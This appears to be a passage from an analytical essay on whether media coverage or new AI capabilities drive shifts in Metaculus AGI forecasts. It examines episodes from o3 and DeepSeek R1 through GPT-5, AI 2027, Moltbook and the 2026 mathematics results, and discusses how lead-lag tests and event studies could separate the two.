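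Lists of release dates also miss some of the most important news. OpenAI published the o3 model's results in December 2024, but Björkegren dates o3 to its April 2025 release, and Andrews and Farboodi don't list it. They also omit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which Wiblin thinks changed programmers' minds about AI agents in late 2025.

A more basic problem is the shortage of data. Suppose the Metaculus date typically moves nine months earlier or later over six weeks. With 30 independent launches, the average change would have a standard error of about 1.6 months, so a true effect of five months would usually be detectable. But only five episodes may have attracted huge attention without much new capability. With five, the standard error is about four months, so coverage would have to move the date by about eight months on average before anyone could distinguish its effect from chance.

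### Tests of what came first

A lead-lag test looks for whether past values of one series help to predict another. It often goes by the name of the economist Clive Granger. In its simplest form, a researcher would fit an equation such as

*F*ₜ = *a* + *φF*ₜ₋₁ + *βM*ₜ₋₁ + *γC*ₜ₋₁ + error

where *t* is this week and *t* − 1 is last week. If *β* is clearly different from zero, last week's coverage helps to predict this week's change in the forecast even for someone who already knows last week's capability news and change in forecast. Real tests usually include several earlier weeks. They need long, regular series whose statistical behavior stays fairly stable, which is a demanding condition for coverage of AI since 2020.

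Researchers should also test for the reverse effect, since forecasts can cause coverage. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, describes in detail how AI takes over AI research in 2027. News articles later reported that its authors had changed their timelines. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published a correction in January 2026. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, which also has a copy of the correction, their estimates had moved gradually, not dramatically. In this case the forecasts changed before the coverage appeared, and some of the coverage exaggerated the change.

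Media coverage can predict a change in forecasts without causing it. Suppose a model comes out on Monday and newspaper coverage peaks on Tuesday. Metaculus users read the technical report on Monday and ignore the newspapers, but take two weeks to update their forecasts. Coverage would then come before most of the change and predict it well, even though the technical report caused it. Andrews and Farboodi expect Metaculus to react more slowly than financial markets because its users don't lose money by waiting.

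Controlling for capability news from the past several weeks would help separate the two effects, but only if people always take about the same time to respond to it. When an announcement and its coverage arrive on the same day, daily data can't show which came first. Hourly data could, but a forecaster who updates an hour after a launch has probably seen both the announcement and people's reactions to it.

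No lead-lag test of AI coverage against AGI forecasts seems to exist, and neither of the two event studies measures AI coverage. The alternative is to look at individual episodes, which can't give an average effect but can contradict some explanations.

### Metaculus since late 2024

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives the Metaculus forecast date for general AI at the start and end of 2025. Saved copies of the question page, some kept by Longterm Wiki, show the forecast at other times. A copy may show a forecast from slightly before it was saved.

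| Date of reading | General AI expected | Some events since the previous reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 22, 2024 | January 2032 | – | Metaculus |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | Discussion of o3's results | Wiblin |
| February 22, 2025 | April 2030 | DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 | Metaculus |
| Late January 2026 | November 2033 | *AI 2027*, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 | Wiblin |
| February 26, 2026 | April 2033 | Moltbook, Matt Shumer's essay | Longterm Wiki |
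| March 15, 2026 | September 2032 | – | Longterm Wiki |
| March 20, 2026 | August 2032 | – | Longterm Wiki |
| Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 | Claude Mythos, a mathematical result in May | Metaculus |

In spring 2023, Metaculus users expected general AI in October 2031. In January 2026, after more than twenty major releases, they expected it in November 2033. The remaining wait had shortened only slightly, from about eight and a half years to a little under eight. Each release brought publicity, and some brought a great deal. If publicity tended to bring the date forward permanently, the effects should have accumulated, but over this period they did not. Publicity could still have had temporary effects, or effects in both directions that canceled out.

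### o3 and DeepSeek R1

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored far higher than earlier models on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. The result greatly surprised specialists, but the public couldn't use the model and mostly had no reason to know about the test.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, on January 20, 2025. A week later, on January 27, the chipmaker Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value, in a sell-off that Björkegren notes commentators attributed to DeepSeek, and R1 became a front-page story. DeepSeek had previewed an early version of R1 in November and released V3, R1's base model, on December 26. Specialists therefore had access to much of the relevant information before the public became interested.

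The Metaculus date moved about six months earlier between the December copy and the start of 2025, and another fifteen months earlier by February 22. Most of the change therefore came after the first reactions to o3. If only technical surprises mattered, the date should have moved soon after o3's results and hardly at all in the last days of January, so the available readings suggest that something else also influenced it.

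But the second period doesn't isolate the effect of the DeepSeek story. Metaculus users may have taken several weeks to respond to o3, and by late February OpenAI had released the smaller o3-mini for anyone to try. According to Wiblin, Sam Altman had also written in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The number of forecasters rose by 62 between the two copies, to 1,499. If those 62 were also the most recent people to forecast, they had about 56% of the total weight, so a change in who was forecasting could explain much of the change in the forecast.

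R1 is also a debatable example of publicity without new capability. It did not clearly outperform the best American models, but it showed that another company could build a strong reasoning model and give it away. A forecaster who thought AGI depended on a few American companies had good reason to shorten their timeline. Björkegren found that the Metaculus date moved by similar amounts around releases of downloadable and proprietary models, so forecasters don't seem to have dismissed downloadable models.

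The classification of o3 also has a weakness. Compared with ChatGPT, o3 got little attention, but it was probably the main subject of conversation that week among people who forecast AI. As in spring 2022, an event that most of the public hasn't heard of can be hard to miss on the websites that forecasters read. A study that measured only newspaper coverage would wrongly treat o3 as a test of the effect of new capabilities alone.

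Daily forecasts from January 20 to 31 would be much more useful than these readings. A jump starting on January 27 would be unusually good evidence that coverage affected forecasts, because the technical facts about R1 had been public for a week and had not changed.

### Publicity without a major new system

Google launched Gemini on December 6, 2023, with a video in which the model seemed to respond immediately to speech and live images. Google had given it still images and written prompts, and had edited out delays. The video should be a good test of whether coverage alone moves forecasts, because it exaggerated what Gemini could do and reporters soon explained how. If it had misled forecasters, their predicted dates for AGI should have moved earlier and then back within days.

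The Metaculus date was almost the same in December 2024 as in spring 2023, so any effect of the Gemini video either disappeared or was offset by later news. Comparing forecasts from just before and just after the video would not isolate its effect either, because other AI news came out around the same time. Anthropic had released Claude 2.1 two weeks before Gemini, and the French company Mistral released a strong downloadable model five days after it. OpenAI's board had also dismissed and reinstated Altman in November, which drew heavy news coverage to AI for reasons unrelated to any model. Gemini was also a real model with good test results, so even a forecaster who never saw the video might have shortened their timeline.

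*AI 2027* is a cleaner example in one respect, because it introduced no AI system. Wiblin thinks the "massive coverage and engagement" it received changed the mood about AI. But Metaculus users had already moved their AGI forecast to April 2030 by February 2025, about six weeks before publication, so *AI 2027* can't have caused the shortening of timelines in early 2025. By January 2026, the forecast was more than three and a half years later than April 2030. *AI 2027* may have affected the forecast in the meantime, but it did not establish a lasting belief that AGI would arrive in 2027.

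Publicity also made the authors seem more certain of that date than they were. According to Wiblin, they expected AI to match the best human programmers about a year and a half later than it does in their story. Someone who took 2027 from the title was therefore copying a forecast the authors hadn't made. But *AI 2027* also came with detailed models and arguments. A forecaster who read them and found them persuasive had learned something, even though AI's capabilities had not changed.

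Two viral episodes followed in early 2026. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents posted messages to each other, became famous in late January. In February, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay warning general readers that AI was about to transform their work. The Metaculus date moved seven months earlier between late January and February 26, and another eight months earlier by March 20, after most of the excitement over both episodes had passed.

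The forecast date kept moving earlier after February and was at November 2030 by the next reading, taken some time between July and October. If the essay and the agents' messages had caused the change, we might expect the date to have moved most in February and then drifted back. The continued movement fits a gradual response to better AI agents at least as well. METR's rating of the best model had more than doubled in February, and programmers had been praising Claude Opus 4.5 since December.

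Forecasts on a platform can also be slow to react. Wiblin says tens of thousands of programmers decided in December that agents had become useful, yet the Metaculus date he gave in late January was still later than it had been a year before. If forecasts responded to Claude Opus 4.5 only in February or March, an event study with a three-week window would miss the response and might attribute it to Moltbook.

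The publicity may also have contained evidence. Moltbook let people watch agents operate with little supervision, although its more startling messages were weak evidence of what the agents could do. Shumer's essay described experiences with recent models, and readers who had not tried those models could reasonably have learned from it. Neither episode therefore had a *C* of exactly zero.

### GPT-5 and longer timelines

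The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 allows a different kind of test, because it drew heavy coverage and disappointed many people. If the amount of coverage alone shortens timelines, forecasters should have moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier after the release. If they respond to the content of the coverage, or to the model itself, their dates could have moved later.

The Metaculus date moved later, from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by January 2026. The change was larger if measured from February 2025, when the date was April 2030. This is evidence against any theory in which more news about AI always makes AGI seem closer. In the equations above, *M* would need a sign as well as a size, since a thousand articles calling a model a failure are unlikely to have the same effect as a thousand calling it a breakthrough.

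The launch of GPT-5 came as little surprise. *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023), a question on Metaculus, drew about 1,200 forecasters, whose combined forecast was August 14, 2025, a week after the actual date. According to Björkegren, the odds for the release week on the betting site Polymarket began to rise on August 3, four days before the launch, and information about how much better GPT-5 would be had been emerging for months. Some disappointed forecasters may have changed their minds before anyone could write a negative review.

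There were also technical reasons to expect AGI later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, concludes that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough well above existing trends, whereas steady fast progress had previously seemed a plausible way to get there. Greenblatt bases this on benchmarks and the length of tasks that models could complete, not on GPT-5's reception.

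Reasoning models had also not generalized as well as people had hoped. Wiblin adds that more than two thirds of their improvement seemed to come from giving them longer to think, and there weren't enough chips to keep increasing that time at the same rate. Reinforcement learning, the method used to train these models, needed enormous amounts of computation for each further gain.

Wiblin is not very confident that these reasons justified longer timelines, because AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when one method stopped producing gains. But the reasons could explain the change in forecasts even if press coverage had no effect. Wiblin also distinguishes the popular story that GPT-5 was a "massive failure" from the discussion among people in the industry, and thinks the story circulated mainly among journalists and academics.

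The move toward later forecasts in late 2025 doesn't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of capabilities. Wiblin says that even on the most pessimistic reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index, AI was advancing as fast then as it ever had, which makes the move look like a change of mood that had little to do with capabilities. But forecasters respond to how progress compares with what they expected. Someone who thought in January 2025 that reasoning models would soon be good at everything could see rapid progress in coding and still be disappointed. For that person, GPT-5 was bad news about capabilities, so coverage and capability news both favored a later forecast.

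At least one forecast changed for a reason unrelated to coverage or new capabilities. The original model behind *AI 2027* left out the tendency for improvements to become harder to find. Correcting this lengthened the forecasters' timelines by one to two years, according to Wiblin. A study that attributed every change to either coverage or new capabilities would misclassify this correction.

### Mid-2026 and the mathematics results

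Metaculus's latest forecast date for general AI is November 2030, almost three years earlier than its January 2026 forecast. In a copy of Metaculus from December 2024, the date was January 2032, so it has moved fourteen months earlier since then. Over the same period, the date for weakly general AI moved nine months later, from December 2026 to September 2027. A general mood of excitement should have brought both dates forward.

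Some of this is mechanical. In 2024 the forecast date for weakly general AI was so close that it had to move later when two years passed without any system meeting all the conditions. Still, forecasters evidently paid attention to what each question required.

The spread of forecasts for general AI changed too. In December 2024, the middle half of the combined Metaculus forecast ran from July 2027 to April 2043. By the latest reading, it ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Metaculus users had not become more confident that AGI would arrive almost immediately, but they thought arrival in the 2040s was much less likely. New evidence, forecasters copying each other, or both could explain this narrowing.

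Some specialists base their forecast dates on explicit models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI will be able to automate coding by assuming that the benefit from AI assistance grows exponentially. The benefit is the speedup minus one, so a team that works twice as fast has a benefit of 1. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI had already doubled coding speed, with a rough lower bound of a 1.04x speedup.

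None of this uses media coverage, but the starting value is partly a judgment. The model makes it clear that mood could affect the forecast there, but doesn't prevent it. If excitement about agents led a forecaster to estimate a speedup of 2 when the truth was 1.5, the estimated benefit would be twice the true one, and the forecast date would be too early by one doubling time of the benefit. With a speedup of 1.04, the benefit would be a twenty-fifth of what it is at 2, and the date would be between four and five doubling times later.

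The mathematics results of October to December 2026 were a large advance and received a great deal of publicity, so a later change in forecasts could be due to either or both. Researchers can still compare forecasts on different questions. None of the Metaculus tests for general AI requires research mathematics, so forecasters should move their predicted date for general AI earlier only if they think a proof of a famous conjecture is evidence about AI progress in general.

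Dwarkesh Patel gave one such reason, which is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does well. If other forecasters reason the same way, their dates for automating AI research should move more than their dates for milestones that depend on robotics, whereas both should move by similar amounts if the forecasters are simply excited. Metaculus's forecast of November 2030 predates most of the autumn results, so it is a baseline for this comparison.

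Some people would dispute that the results were major news about progress toward AGI, because mathematical proofs are easy to check and companies can train models on such problems by automatically rewarding correct answers. Wiblin raised a related doubt about an earlier result. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a well-known geometry puzzle. Few mathematicians had been trying to disprove it, because they thought it was true, and the proof used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics that most of them would not have known.

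AI was much less impressive at open-ended work. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm run by an AI manager. After two months, the café had spent about $16,000 of its original $18,000, and the manager had ordered 120 eggs with no way to cook them. A forecaster who thinks AGI depends on this kind of work could be amazed by the mathematics without changing their forecast date for it.

### Lasting changes and reversals

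It is tempting to assume that a change in forecasts was justified if it lasted and hype if it reversed. Neither inference is safe.

A change in a forecast can last because nobody corrects it. If someone forecasts on Metaculus in a moment of excitement and never returns, their forecast still counts, though with less and less weight. Continued publicity could also sustain a mistaken belief for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that money on betting sites stays tied up until the question resolves, so skeptics have little reason to correct a wrong price for a distant event. The review also warns that wealthy participants with a stake in AI companies could influence prices in markets where few people trade.

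A forecaster who raises an estimate and later lowers it again may also be responding to evidence rather than coverage. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, raises it to 55% after seeing a reasoning model solve difficult problems, and returns to 40% when the model turns out to be bad at everything else. Both changes could be correct given the evidence available at the time. Something like this may have happened in 2025.

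The Metaculus record also makes it hard to apply the simple rule that a shift in forecasts was hype if it later reversed. Timelines shortened in early 2025, but that shift had reversed by January 2026, so the rule would count it as hype. The longer timelines of late 2025 reversed as well, and by the latest reading the forecast date was only seven months later than in February 2025. The rule would therefore also count the pessimism as hype, including the technical arguments for it.

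A better test would look for reversals that forecasters could have predicted. Forecasters who use evidence well should not know which way their forecasts will move next, because they should already have made any change they expect. If the predicted AGI date regularly moved earlier when coverage surged and later when it faded, forecasters could have anticipated the reversal, and publicity would be a good explanation for the initial move. Something similar happened after GPT-3 in 2020 and in 2025, but two episodes don't establish a regular pattern.

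Even a forecast that passed this test could be wrong about when AGI will arrive. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check, and Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster progress on benchmarks. If scores rise quickly, those people will have been right about the benchmarks, but Erdil could accept all the scores and still think AGI is decades away.
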